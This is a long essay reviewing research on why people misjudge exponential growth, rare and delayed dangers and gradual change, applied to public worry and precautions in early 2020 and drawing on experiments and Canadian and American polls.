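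In Levy and Tasoff's formula, the median answer of 15,000 corresponds to an α of about 0.3. (Schonger and Sele describe the model differently, as a weighted average of the straight line and the true curve. In that version, the same answer would give an α below 0.01.)

The formula predicts that doubling times should help a little, because ten steps of three days leave less compounding to overlook than thirty steps of one day. But with an α of 0.3, the answer would rise only to about 20,000, far short of 256,000. Doubling times probably help more because they make the calculation easy enough to do in one's head. Thirty days contain ten doublings, which multiply 974 by about a thousand, giving nearly a million. For people who have only the growth rate, Schonger and Sele suggest dividing 72 by the percentage to get the approximate doubling time, which is 2.8 days for growth of 26 percent a day.

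Asking about time instead of infections helped even more. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked two further groups how long the country would take to reach a million infections. For fast growth, the median answer in both groups was 30 days, which is correct. Slowing the growth would delay the millionth infection by 50 days. The median estimate of this delay was 60 days among students told the growth rate and 50 days among those told the doubling time.

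Errors look smaller when measured in days, since answering 40 days instead of 30 is equivalent to a tenfold error in infections. But the choice of unit cannot explain why fewer students underestimated the benefit of slower growth when they were asked about time instead of infections. That share fell from 94 to 44 percent when growth was described by growth rates and from 87 to 36 percent when it was described by doubling times. The wording may have helped, because students asked about time learned from the question that the epidemic would reach a million infections, a number that few in the other groups had come near.

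### Why early action seems to achieve so little

Students' least accurate estimates were of how many infections slowing the epidemic would prevent. This is partly because the fast epidemic reaches about a million infections and the slow one about 13,000, so slowing it prevents almost all of the infections. Anyone who underestimates the fast epidemic's total will underestimate the number prevented by about the same factor.

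Delaying the measures also seems much less harmful than it is. If they began on day 15, the total on day 30 would be about 114,000 instead of 13,000. To someone with an α of 0, the delay seems to add about 2,500 infections, when it adds about 100,000.

The students' estimates were still lower than this explains. Among those who answered the question about avoided infections first, 66 percent of the growth-rate group and 76 percent of the doubling-time group gave a figure smaller than the difference between their own later estimates for fast and slow growth. Schonger and Sele do not establish why, but many students may have made a single rough guess instead of the two difficult estimates and the subtraction that the question requires.

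An error of this size could change a decision. In the earlier example of the cost-loss rule, a precaution was worthwhile if the probability of harm was above 4 percent. The median student who was told the growth rate underestimated by a factor of 115. Someone who underestimated the harm a precaution would prevent by that much would need a probability above 100 percent to act, so the precaution would never seem worthwhile. The median error in the doubling-time group was a factor of 12, and someone who made that error would wait until the probability reached 48 percent.

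Most students knew about the bias. At the end of the experiment, 83 percent of those told the growth rate and 91 percent of those told the doubling time said that most other participants' estimates for fast growth were too low. Schonger and Sele compare them to people who recognise an optical illusion and still see it. A simpler explanation is that knowing people guess too low doesn't tell you how much higher to go. A student who first thought of 8,000 might have raised it to 15,000 and thought that was more than enough. The researchers asked only about other participants, so some students may also have thought they were exceptions.

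### Estimates of real outbreaks

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, looked for the same error in people's beliefs about the actual epidemic. In the second half of March 2020, they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them how many cases the country had on each day from 17 to 21 March. On average, participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. Their estimates were close to a straight line and understated the growth over the five days by 45.7 percent.

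Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did. They also gave higher estimates than liberals for the first three days, so they had not simply assumed that there were few cases. But the task partly tests memory. Someone who had barely followed the news and guessed similar numbers for every day would also have understated the growth, even if they had no particular trouble with exponentials.

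Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-Growth Prediction Bias and Compliance with Safety Measures*, avoided this problem by showing people the figures. Participants from 43 countries saw case counts for three successive weeks from Germany, the United States, France or Spain, without the country's name. They then predicted the next two weeks and could earn extra money for coming within 5 percent. In the later phase of these outbreaks, the median prediction for the fourth week was 9,500, against a true average of 17,450, and for the fifth week it was 18,000, against 55,934. With earlier phases included, the median participant missed 42 percent of the growth up to the fourth week and 46 percent up to the fifth, measured on a logarithmic scale.

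Some of that shortfall may not be a mistake. Case counts in a real outbreak can start growing faster, for instance when testing expands, and nobody could have foreseen that from three numbers. The predictions did curve upwards, though less than the actual counts.

Banerjee and colleagues also found that participants in countries with at least 1,000 cases underestimated growth more than those in countries with fewer than 100. We would expect the opposite if living through an outbreak taught people to recognise exponential growth. The researchers call the result perplexing and suggest that hope or reassuring messages may explain it, but the countries also differed in many other ways.

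### Corrections

Lammers and colleagues then tried two ways of correcting the error. In one experiment, some participants read a short warning that people often imagine a steady increase, when American cases were doubling every three days. They gave estimates that curved more steeply and expressed more support for social distancing than those who did not read it. But they also learned from the warning that the outbreak was growing fast, and may have inferred from it which attitude the researchers hoped for.

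The other experiment is more informative because all participants learned the same facts, the current number of cases and the doubling time, and the groups differed only in whether they had help working through them. Everyone estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but some first made estimates at three-day intervals. Their final estimates were on average 173 percent higher than those of people who answered in one step, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown.

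Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated this experiment with German politics students in November 2020. The students learned that the United States had about 25,000 confirmed infections on 22 March and 50,000 on 25 March, then estimated the number on 9 April. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million by that date. One group of 61 students were advised to double the number every three days and had space to write down the steps, while 63 others had no help. Those with help gave estimates 142 percent higher on average.

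The help also raised approval of limits on social contact by about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. It made no clear difference to approval of closing restaurants, compulsory masks or splitting school lessons between classroom and home. Jäckle and Ettensperger note that they could have missed modest effects because their sample was small. The one clear result among the four could also be partly luck.

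They also suspect, from the pattern of answers, that 10 to 15 percent of the participants in the original American experiment did not read the questions properly or clicked at random. Careless answers to this kind of question tend to be too high, so they may have distorted the averages. The German students gave similar results without that problem, so the benefit of working in steps is probably real, but 173 percent is not a precise measure of it.

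The format of the data also affects how accurately people judge growth. Banerjee and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see past cases as numbers or as a graph, and those who saw numbers made smaller errors. Levy and Tasoff found that adding a graph to questions about savings had no effect.

Some newspapers and websites used logarithmic graphs, in which each step up the axis multiplies the number of cases and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, tested such graphs on 95 Lithuanian students, using invented case counts for Spain, Finland and the Czech Republic. The students had to say whether the Czech outbreak would develop like the large Spanish one or the small Finnish one. With a logarithmic graph, 96 percent answered correctly, compared with 60 percent with an ordinary one. But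 only 42 percent could read the number of Spanish cases on a given day from the logarithmic graph, compared with 86 percent from the ordinary one. A health agency that uses a logarithmic graph to show where an outbreak is heading may therefore leave many people misreading its current size.

### From stated support to behaviour

Lammers and colleagues and the German team measured people's approval of rules minutes after they made their estimates. None of the experiments in this section followed people to see whether they actually stayed at home.

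Banerjee and colleagues asked people how often they washed their hands, used sanitiser and wore masks. The more people underestimated growth, the less they reported taking these precautions, the more acceptable they found it for others to break the guidelines, and the happier they were with their government's response. However, most of the estimates for people's own precautions were not statistically significant at the 5 percent level. People may also exaggerate their good habits, and the researchers say they cannot tell whether misjudging growth caused the differences. For example, a careful person might both think harder about the prediction and wash their hands more often.

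More evidence comes from personal finance, where the same error makes savings look less rewarding and debts cheaper than they are. Levy and Tasoff found that Americans who compounded correctly had 55 to 90 percent more savings than those who ignored compounding, after controlling for income, age and education. This is again a correlation, but it concerns money people had actually saved.

Two years into the pandemic, few studies had examined exponential growth bias in epidemics. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) reported that by February 2022 they had searched five databases for a planned systematic review and found about a dozen suitable studies. They considered these too different to combine statistically.

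### Missing skill or misleading intuition

A well-known puzzle about growth seems to support the idea that intuition overrides analysis. A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and people are asked when it covered half the lake. Many answer day 24, but the correct answer is day 47, because the patch was half as large the day before. As with the bat-and-ball problem, anyone who stops to check the intuitive answer can correct it, here without any calculation.

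To estimate infections after 30 days of 26 percent growth, a student who distrusts the first number that comes to mind still needs a method for finding a better one. Schonger and Sele asked for intuitive answers, so their results cannot show how many students had such a method. The results do show that intuition is poor at this task, as the dual-process account would predict.

Levy and Tasoff's survey is a better test of analysis. They gave 569 Americans up to a week to answer questions about investments and paid up to 80 cents for each accurate answer. They did not forbid calculators or help from friends. In one question, participants had to work out how much $100 would be worth after growing by 10 percent in each of 20 periods. The correct answer is $673, while ignoring compounding gives $300. Over ten questions, only 4 percent of participants were almost exactly right, with an α between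 0.99 and 1.01. The median α was 0.53.

The payments were small, and some participants may have answered without much thought. But a third of them had an α within a thousandth of zero, which means their answers almost exactly matched simple interest. Intuition would not produce such a close match over a series of questions, so they must have calculated carefully using the wrong rule. Three-quarters of the sample gave exactly the right answer when the money grew for only one period, so they could work out a percentage. The step they missed was applying it to a total that had already grown.

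General education does not seem to provide that step. Levy and Tasoff found no correlation between α and education. In Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' study, computing students initially did no better than students of foreign languages, although they had taken far more mathematics. After a short lesson on reading the graphs, both groups improved, and the computing students improved more. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues attribute the initial errors to a fast, habitual tendency to read graphs as straight lines. A lack of specific knowledge would explain the results equally well, because the lesson could have helped either by weakening a habit or by teaching a missing skill.

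Lammers and colleagues changed people's stated views, at least slightly, by helping them with the arithmetic, without using frightening pictures or stories about patients. This help would have changed little if people in March 2020 had already understood how fast the virus could spread. The result therefore suggests that some people were calm because they had miscalculated the danger or had never tried to calculate it. It does not show that analysis works without feeling, because the larger numbers may themselves have caused alarm.

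## Experiments on rare, delayed and gradual dangers

The experiments on exponential growth gave people numbers, but people judge many everyday dangers without numbers, from what has happened to them and to others around them. Psychologists call this a decision from experience. In a decision from description, someone tells the person the possible outcomes and their odds. People can make opposite choices about the same risk depending on how they learned about it.

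### Sampling cards and reading odds

In 2004, Weber, Shafir and Blais gave 110 students at Ohio State University two decks of 50 cards. Every card in one deck was worth $9. In the other, 45 cards were worth $10 and five were worth nothing, so a card from either deck was worth $9 on average. Without knowing what the decks contained, the students turned over as many cards as they liked, putting each one back, and then chose a deck for a draw that could earn them real money. Of these students, 24 percent chose the deck with the sure $9, compared with 72 percent of another 55 students who saw pie charts of what each deck contained.

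When the rare card was a prize, the difference reversed. Offered a sure $1 or a 10 percent chance of $10, 68 percent of the students who sampled took the dollar, compared with 40 percent of those who saw the charts. In both cases, the students who sampled behaved as if the rare card hardly mattered.

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), found the same pattern with losses, which are closer to a real hazard. In one problem, students in Haifa could accept a sure loss of 3 points or run a 10 percent chance of losing 32. The sure loss works like insurance and is slightly better, because the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Among students who read the odds, 64 percent accepted the sure loss, compared with 28 percent of those who learned by pressing buttons on a screen. Across six problems, the two groups' choices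 differed by an average of 36 percentage points, although only 25 students in each group answered any one problem.

These results complicate Weber's claim that personal experience makes people act more readily than statistics do, because the people who had only statistics were more cautious. The claim still holds if "experience" means experience of harm, since the students who sampled had mostly seen nothing bad happen. But the experiments show that people will act on a described risk if they have to choose and have no reassuring experience. Neither condition held for most people in February 2020, who had years of reassuring experience and were under no pressure to choose.

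Weber attributes the underweighting of rare events to the extra weight that people give to recent outcomes. The simplest learning rule of this kind is

new impression = (1 − w) × old impression + w × latest outcome,

where w is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a flood has a 2 percent chance of striking each year and does 100 units of damage, so it costs 2 units a year on average. A resident with a w of 0.2 and no memory of floods has an impression of zero. A flood raises it to 20, ten times the correct figure. Each quiet year then lowers it by a fifth, so it is back to about 2 after ten years and down to 0.2 after twenty. Over the long run, this resident's impression is too low in about four years out of five and too high in the rest.

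Many people at risk of flooding never experience a first flood. If the chance of a flood is 2 percent each year, about 67 percent of people at risk (0.98²⁰) would go 20 years without one and so have no flood to remember.

Weber and colleagues simulated a related rule, in which each good outcome makes a person more likely to choose the same deck again. The simulation predicted that 51 percent of students would choose the sure $9, but only 24 percent did. The prediction fell to 34 percent when the researchers accounted for people who never draw a blank card and so see one deck that always pays $10 and another that always pays $9. After ten draws from the risky deck, 35 percent of people would have drawn no blank card.

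### How much of the effect comes from small samples

Someone who has never seen the blank card is badly informed, which is different from giving a known danger too little weight. Small samples make this common. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the median student drew only 15 times. The researchers calculated that if 1,000 people each drew 20 times from a deck with a 10 percent chance of a rare outcome, they would see it twice on average, but 392 of them would see it once or never, and 323 would see it three times or more. In the experiment, 78 percent of students saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who had seen the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

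Fox and Hadar attributed the underweighting of rare events to sampling error, according to *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013). Barron and Ursino argue that sampling error does not fully explain it.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) provides the best evidence on this, combining more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The difference between experience and description was real but smaller than in the early study, at 10 to 13 percentage points depending on the measure. It was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, as is usually the case when someone is deciding whether to take a precaution. When people could sample as much as they liked, they made more than a third of their choices without having seen every possible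 outcome.

Wulff and colleagues conclude that sampling error is the largest cause of the difference but not the only one, though they do not put a single figure on its share. In studies designed to reduce or remove sampling error, an average difference of 14.8 points remained, with results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also looked at choices by people who happened to see outcomes at close to their true frequency. A difference remained in five of the six problems with enough such choices to analyse.

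Wulff and colleagues' results also count against the learning rule. Recent draws predicted choices better than early ones when people decided when to stop sampling, but the order made no difference when the experimenter set the number of draws. A rule that gives the latest outcome extra weight should produce the effect in both cases. People may have stopped soon after a draw that made up their minds. If so, people who have lived through quiet decades underestimate a rare danger mainly because they have seen so little of it, and fading memories matter less than Weber thought.

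People also made fairly good use of the samples they had. They chose the option with the higher average in their own sample 66 percent of the time when they had seen every possible outcome, and 89 percent of the time when they had missed an outcome. People who read the odds chose the option with the higher expected value only 55 percent of the time. So a person who ignores a danger after 20 safe years may be reasoning sensibly from a misleading record. This fits the poor-information explanation at least as well as the dual-process account.

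### When a vivid outcome crowds out the odds

People who read the odds tend to give a rare outcome more weight than its probability deserves. If the outcome is frightening, they may hardly attend to the probability at all. The main evidence is an experiment in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001), in which people offered $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one is worth about 10 cents, so they offered some 70 times too much.

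Details in Sunstein and Zeckhauser's *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010) limit what the experiment can prove. Participants only imagined the shock, which the researchers described as painful but not dangerous, and each participant saw only one of the two probabilities. Someone who saw both would probably have offered much less to avoid the shock at the lower probability.

Sunstein and Zeckhauser looked for the same effect in a more realistic case by asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. They varied the size of the risk and whether the question described the cancer in gruesome detail. These are the results from Harvard.

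| Cancer risk removed | Plain description: mean (median) | Gruesome description: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $241 ($100) | $250 ($100) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 ($25) | $211 ($200) |

A tenfold larger risk raised the average payment about fourfold when the description was plain, but made little difference when it was gruesome. Students at the University of Chicago gave the same four medians, but the groups were very small, one with only 13 students, so the agreement may be partly due to chance.

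FORRT's atlas lists only one attempt to replicate *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, part of a large project called Many Labs 2, and classes it as a failure. The project tested a related finding about pleasant outcomes. Rottenstreich and Hsee had found that people preferred a less emotional prize when they were certain to get it, but a more emotional one when the chance of winning was low. Many Labs 2 found a very small effect in the opposite direction (d = −0.08, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations). This weakens the general theory that emotional outcomes make people insensitive to probability, but it does not test the shock experiment.

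*Money does not stink* gives the theory better support. In its experiment, participants made choices with real consequences, risking either a foul smell or a loss of money. The researchers set each monetary loss at the amount the person would pay to avoid the smell, so each person valued the two outcomes as equally bad. Participants still gave less attention to probability when the gamble involved smells. Rottenstreich and Hsee did not match their $20 loss and their electric shock in this way.

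People seem to give rare dangers too little weight in the results on experience and far too much in the results on vivid outcomes. These findings are compatible because the same person can do both at different times. Someone who has never had a flood, and is not thinking about floods, spends nothing on protection whatever the odds. If a neighbour's house floods, the person starts to picture their own under water and may pay almost as much to avoid a small chance of a flood as a large one. Their behaviour changes much more when they start thinking about the danger than when its probability later changes.

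Sunstein and Zeckhauser describe how, during the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia, which almost certainly put them in more danger than staying near home. They also cite research in which discussing a small risk made people more worried, even when the discussion was mostly credible reassurance. Based on that research, one might have expected the public to become somewhat alarmed when officials kept saying in February 2020 that the risk was low.

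New worries may also reduce old ones. Weber describes an experiment in which Argentine farmers rated their concerns before and after seeing a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They became more worried about climate and less worried about politics, although the political situation had not changed. If people can worry about only so much at once, whether they notice a distant outbreak may depend partly on what else is in the news.

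### Harm that comes later

People also give harm less weight if it is further in the future, which economists call discounting. Some discounting is reasonable, since money set aside now earns interest before the bill arrives. Under exponential discounting, the weight falls by the same proportion in every year of delay. A harm of size A that is t years away counts as

A / (1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly discount rate. Hyperbolic discounting describes people's actual choices better. It reduces the weight sharply at first and then more slowly, as in

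A / (1 + kt),

where k sets how steep the curve is. In the following comparison, r and k are both 1, so both formulas halve the weight of a harm that is a year away. Few people would discount a serious harm that heavily, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

| Delay | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 1 year | 50 | 50 |
| 5 years | 3.1 | 16.7 |
| 6 years | 1.6 | 14.3 |

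Hyperbolic discounting can make people abandon their plans. Suppose a precaution costs $60 and prevents $100 of harm a year later. Five years before the payment is due, a hyperbolic discounter might value the cost at $10 and the benefit at $14.30, so the precaution seems worthwhile. When the payment is due, the same person values the cost at $60 and the benefit at $50, and puts it off. An exponential discounter with the same first-year rate would have rejected the precaution at both times.

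Weber calls hyperbolic discounting "mostly a restatement of the phenomenon". The formula describes the special weight people give to the present without explaining it, and one could fit a value of k to almost any amount of procrastination. To explain the pattern, psychologists need a cause they can test separately.

Weber discusses two possible explanations for why people discount the future. Trope and Liberman propose that people think of distant events in abstract terms, which stir little feeling, and of near events in concrete detail. For example, people may think of coastal flooding in 30 years only as a general possibility, but think about which windows to board up when a hurricane is due tomorrow. This explanation fits the dual-process account well. Weber and Johnson propose instead that people first think of reasons to have something now, which makes it harder to think of reasons to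 wait. When Weber and others asked people in an experiment to list the reasons for waiting first, their discounting fell sharply. The result suggests that the order of people's thoughts can cause some of their impatience, without any change in how vivid the future seems.

In one experiment in *Climate Risk Communication*, Dutt and Gonzalez varied the delay, cost and probability of harm. Participants could pay a $6 carbon tax immediately or risk a tax of $18 or $36, with a probability of 20 or 80 percent, after 10 or 60 years. Forty-three people read these figures, while another 44 learned them by pressing buttons and waiting one second for each year of delay. Those who read the figures took more risks when the later tax was smaller or further away. Those who pressed buttons responded more strongly to probability, but neither the size of the later tax nor the delay affected their choices.

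A wait of 60 seconds is a poor substitute for 60 years, so little can be inferred about real delays from the lack of an effect among participants who sampled. The result for those who read the figures is also hard to interpret. Participants who waited earned interest on a $5 balance, which grew to $16.41 over 60 years, enough to cover most of the $18 tax. Many may have chosen to wait because it paid better.

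### Gradual change and shifting baselines

People may not notice a gradual danger even when it is present every day, because they get used to each new level. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) examined how quickly people's sense of normal weather shifts, using 2.18 billion tweets sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. The researchers counted tweets about the weather in each county and week, and compared the temperature with that county's average for the same week in 1981–1990. People tweeted more about unusual temperatures, but less so if their county had recently had similar ones. Unusual cold stopped attracting extra comment after about five years in a row. From this pattern, Moore and colleagues estimated that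 people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier, with the more recent of those years counting most.

To check whether people had stopped commenting because they no longer minded the temperatures, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these tweets more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures.

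When the baseline trails a few years behind, steady warming always seems small. If temperatures rise 0.03°C a year and the baseline is five years old, the present seems only 0.15°C warmer than normal, however hot it has become. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to high-emissions climate projections and found that Americans would experience the weather as cooler than expected in 26 percent of years this century. That projection assumes people will keep adjusting as they did in tweets covering less than three years. People may also stop talking about the heat but remain worried about climate change, and tweet counts don't measure that worry.

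Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested a way to make gradual change easier to see. Some participants saw a graph of winter temperatures in a fictional town, and others saw a record of whether the town's lake had frozen each winter. The researchers generated both data sets to have equally strong trends over time. Across experiments with 799 people, those who saw the lake record rated the impact of climate change on the town higher (d = 0.40). If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average person in the lake group gave a higher rating than about 66 percent of the temperature group. *Informing the Boiling Frog*, the team's account of the research, reports that the lake group also thought the temperature had risen more, although they had not seen any temperatures.

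In follow-up experiments with 398 people, those who saw a yes-or-no record were more likely to report a sudden shift in the data, and agreed more closely on when it happened. The team calls this an illusion because the underlying change was gradual. Frozen lakes also bring skating to mind, so emotion may have added to the effect. The experiments did not test whether the lake record made anyone more willing to act.

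Epidemics have yes-or-no records too, such as whether a county has reported a case. The lake experiments suggest that people would see the change from no to yes as a sudden break. The change would also come late, because a county that reported its first case in March 2020 probably already had an undetected epidemic.

### Application to an epidemic that doubles in days

Shifting baselines explain little about the response to COVID-19, because they take years to form. Cases that double every three days grow about fivefold in a week, so someone who took last week as normal would still see a large increase every week.

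Discounting also acts too slowly to explain why people would ignore a harm only weeks away, at least at the rates in the example above. If a person gave a harm half its weight when it was a year away, a harm six weeks away would keep about 90 percent of its weight under either formula. Discounting could make sensible people ignore an epidemic due in April only if the curve dropped steeply within the first few weeks. It is more relevant to a government that put off buying masks in 2015 because the emergency might be decades away.

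The work on decisions from experience applies best to the years before 2020, when people in places hit by SARS had a serious outbreak in their sample of experience and most others did not. The comparison with card decks is less exact once a virus is spreading, because the odds in a deck stay the same, while those in an unchecked epidemic get worse every day. If a person's risk of infection doubles every three days, their average risk over the past 30 days is about a sixth of today's risk, and today's risk is about a tenth of what it will be in ten days. Giving extra weight to recent events, which makes people misjudge the risk of floods, would make their estimates more accurate here, though still too low.

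People in early 2020 also had both kinds of information at once. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) includes pandemics among the risks that people learn about both from descriptions, such as warnings, and from experience. A commuter could read about Wuhan in the morning and then spend an ordinary day at work. The card experiments gave each group only one kind of information, so they cannot show which kind would influence people more when the two conflict.

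If the epidemic doubles every three days, a person's risk rises a hundredfold in 20 days, about the same increase as from the 1 percent to the 99 percent chance of a shock in the electric-shock experiment. That experiment, if it holds up, suggests that someone who already pictured the disease vividly at the start would take only slightly more precautions by then. Someone who did not would go on as before until a photograph of a hospital ward or a friend's illness made them imagine catching it.

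## Surveys of what people felt and did in early 2020

Polls from January 2020 onwards only partly support the dual-process account's prediction of calm in February and fear in March. Many people worried early, but mostly about danger to others.

### Threats to the world and to oneself

On 24–26 January, when the United States had a handful of confirmed cases, the polling company Morning Consult found that 37 percent of American adults were very concerned about the virus spreading in the country. People already saw less danger to those close to them than to the population in general. In a January poll of 2,200 Americans listed by the data aggregator Statista, almost half thought it very unlikely that the virus would affect a family member.

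Ipsos surveyed 1,402 Canadians on 27 and 28 January for *Majority of Canadians (87%) Aware of the Coronavirus* (2020). Of these, 49 percent saw a high or very high threat to the world, 30 percent to Canada, 24 percent to their province, and 16 percent to themselves and their family. From 7 to 9 February, Ipsos put a similar question to 8,001 people in eight countries. The figures below, from Ipsos' *Coronavirus* (2020), are the share who saw a high or very high threat and the share who would consider avoiding large gatherings.

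| Country | Threat to the world | Threat to own country | Threat to self | Would consider avoiding large gatherings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 55% | 32% | 14% | 40% |
| Canada | 42% | 17% | 6% | 32% |
| France | 49% | 22% | 10% | 32% |
| United Kingdom | 43% | 19% | 9% | 29% |
| Australia | 61% | 39% | 15% | 39% |
| Germany | 47% | 16% | 10% | 40% |
| Japan | 66% | 49% | 16% | 67% |
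| Russia | 42% | 26% | 8% | 52% |

Canadians seem to have become calmer between the two surveys, although cases worldwide were rising quickly. The share who saw a high threat to Canada fell from 30 to 17 percent. Ipsos used different online panels, which may explain some of the fall, but two weeks with little happening in Canada may also have reassured people.

A person can see a large threat to the world and a small one to themselves without making a mistake. Suppose someone in January saw a 30 percent chance of a pandemic that would infect half of humanity and kill 1 percent of those infected. They would put their own chance of dying in it at only 0.15 percent. The threat to the world also included the disaster that had already begun in Wuhan.

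The size of the gap depends on the wording too. When the health policy organisation KFF asked Americans in February whether they were concerned, 55 percent said they were concerned about a major American outbreak and 43 percent about themselves or a relative catching the virus (*Most Americans are Concerned That There Will Be a Major Coronavirus Outbreak*, 2020). People will more readily say they have some concern about a small risk than call it a high threat.

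In February 2020, about as many Americans were worried about the coronavirus as about flu. AP-NORC's *Few Americans Worry about Coronavirus Infection* (2020) reports a survey of 1,074 adults on 13–16 February. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, recruits its panel by random sampling, so its figures are less prone to bias than those of most online polls. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Flu scarier than coronavirus for Americans, February poll finds*, 22 percent were very or extremely worried that they or a relative would catch the coronavirus, and 23 percent felt that way about flu. Flu had killed more than 10,000 Americans that winter, and no one in the country was known to have died of the coronavirus. People who compared the risks that week had good reason to worry more about flu, though they may have been wrong if they expected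 the comparison to hold in April.

### Who worried in February

A breakdown in KFF's *The Public’s Awareness Of and Concerns About Coronavirus* suggests that college graduates were not among the first to worry about the virus. They should have been if education makes people give more weight to statistics, as Weber expects, because in February most Americans knew the virus only from the news.

| Group | Had heard "a lot" about the outbreak | Concerned about infection of self or family |
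|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 49% | 53% |
| Some college | 55% | 39% |
| College graduates | 66% | 34% |

Graduates were the best-informed group and the least concerned. Americans with less education had more to fear from an outbreak, because they tend to have poorer health and jobs that they cannot do from home, so the graduates' lower concern does not mean that they reasoned worse. Concern was higher among people in fair or poor health, at 60 percent against 39 percent for others, and it rose with age from 34 percent among those under 30 to 54 percent among those over 64. People seem to have had some sense of their own vulnerability before anyone nearby had died.

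Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #200271* (2020), a larger online poll of 2,201 adults from 28 February to 1 March, shows a weaker version of the same pattern. Among college graduates, 36 percent were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States, compared with 43 percent of other adults, though 76 percent of each group were at least somewhat concerned. When the company repeated the question on 13–16 March in *National Tracking Poll #200346* (2020), the shares who were very concerned were almost equal, at 46 and 47 percent. Education is a crude stand-in for analytic thinking, but these figures give no sign that more analytic people worried earlier.

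Political loyalty made a larger difference. In the first of these polls, 52 percent of Democrats and 31 percent of Republicans were very concerned, although both could read the same case counts. In the second poll, two weeks later, the shares were 58 and 41 percent. That poll began on the day President Trump declared a national emergency, which may have made some Republicans more concerned. The idea that people take their cue from those they trust predicts this kind of difference, which a theory about near and vivid danger does not.

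### The rise in March

Four pollsters asked similar questions more than once. Marist Poll's *Concerns About Coronavirus, But Not Close to Home* (2020) reports that 44 percent of Americans were concerned in early February that the virus would spread in their community. PBS's *7 in 10 Americans worry novel coronavirus will spread in their communities* later put the figure at 70 percent. Medical Xpress' *Number of Americans concerned about coronavirus spikes, AP-NORC poll finds* (2020) reports a March follow-up to the AP-NORC poll. The Canadian figures come from Angus Reid Institute's *COVID-19 Concern*, except those for the last date, which come from Statista's *Percentage of respondents in Canada who were concerned about coronavirus infection*.

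| Question | January or February | Around 1–6 March | Mid-March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about spread in the US (Morning Consult) | 37% | 41% | 46% |
| Concerned about spread in own community, US (Marist Poll) | 44% | | 70% |
| At least somewhat worried about infection of self or family, US (AP-NORC) | 45% | | about 67% |
| Concerned about becoming sick, Canada (Angus Reid Institute) | 30% | 40% | 57% |

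Personal worry rose steeply. In Canada, it rose by 10 points in the month before 5–6 March and by another 17 points in the following nine days or so. Concern about the United States as a whole rose by only 9 points in seven weeks, partly because so many people were already concerned in January. Even in mid-March, a HuffPost/YouGov poll found more Americans at least somewhat concerned about spread in the country (70 percent) than about themselves or a family member (61 percent).

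Wise and colleagues surveyed Americans in the first days after WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic on 11 March. People's estimates of their own risk rose sharply within five days, and those who thought infection was more likely took more precautions, according to *Does the Coronavirus Epidemic Take Advantage of Human Optimism Bias?* (Bottemanne, Morlaàs and colleagues, 2020).

People's worry about themselves jumped when the danger came near, which fits the dual-process account. But the risk to each person had also grown enormously by then, so someone relying on statistics would have become more worried in the same weeks. National polls also cannot separate the effect of local deaths from that of official announcements and cancelled events. The age pattern is a little more informative. Between Morning Consult's two March polls, the share who were very concerned rose from 43 to 50 percent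 among people over 64 and stayed at 38 or 39 percent among those under 30. If fear had simply followed frightening news, it should have risen in both groups, so the difference suggests that people took some account of who was likely to die.

### What people had done by February

Worry in February led to little visible change in behavior. According to Marist Poll, 66 percent of Americans considered the virus a real threat in early February, but only 1 percent had changed their travel plans because of it. KFF found later that month that 13 percent had changed or cancelled travel, 9 percent had bought or worn a mask, and 19 percent had done at least one of the two. Few Americans had a trip to China to cancel, and officials were not yet asking them to do much else, so these figures may be weak evidence of what they were willing to do.

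Many Canadians took precautions without feeling in much danger. Leger (2020), a polling company, surveyed 2,364 Canadians on 7–10 February, and three in ten said they were taking precautions specifically to protect themselves and their immediate family. In the Ipsos survey, conducted on almost the same days, only 6 percent of Canadians saw a high threat to themselves, and another 18 percent saw a moderate one. The two surveys had different samples, and many of the precautions probably took as little effort as washing hands more often. Still, this is some evidence that people will take an easy precaution against a danger they do not feel strongly, as they should under the cost-loss rule.

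People were much more willing to support measures that affected others than measures that affected them. In every country in the Ipsos survey, between 74 and 86 percent supported compulsory quarantine for anyone who might be infected, but only 3 to 8 percent would consider staying away from work or school. Public opposition therefore did not hold back governments that hesitated over quarantine in early February, though closing workplaces would have had less support.

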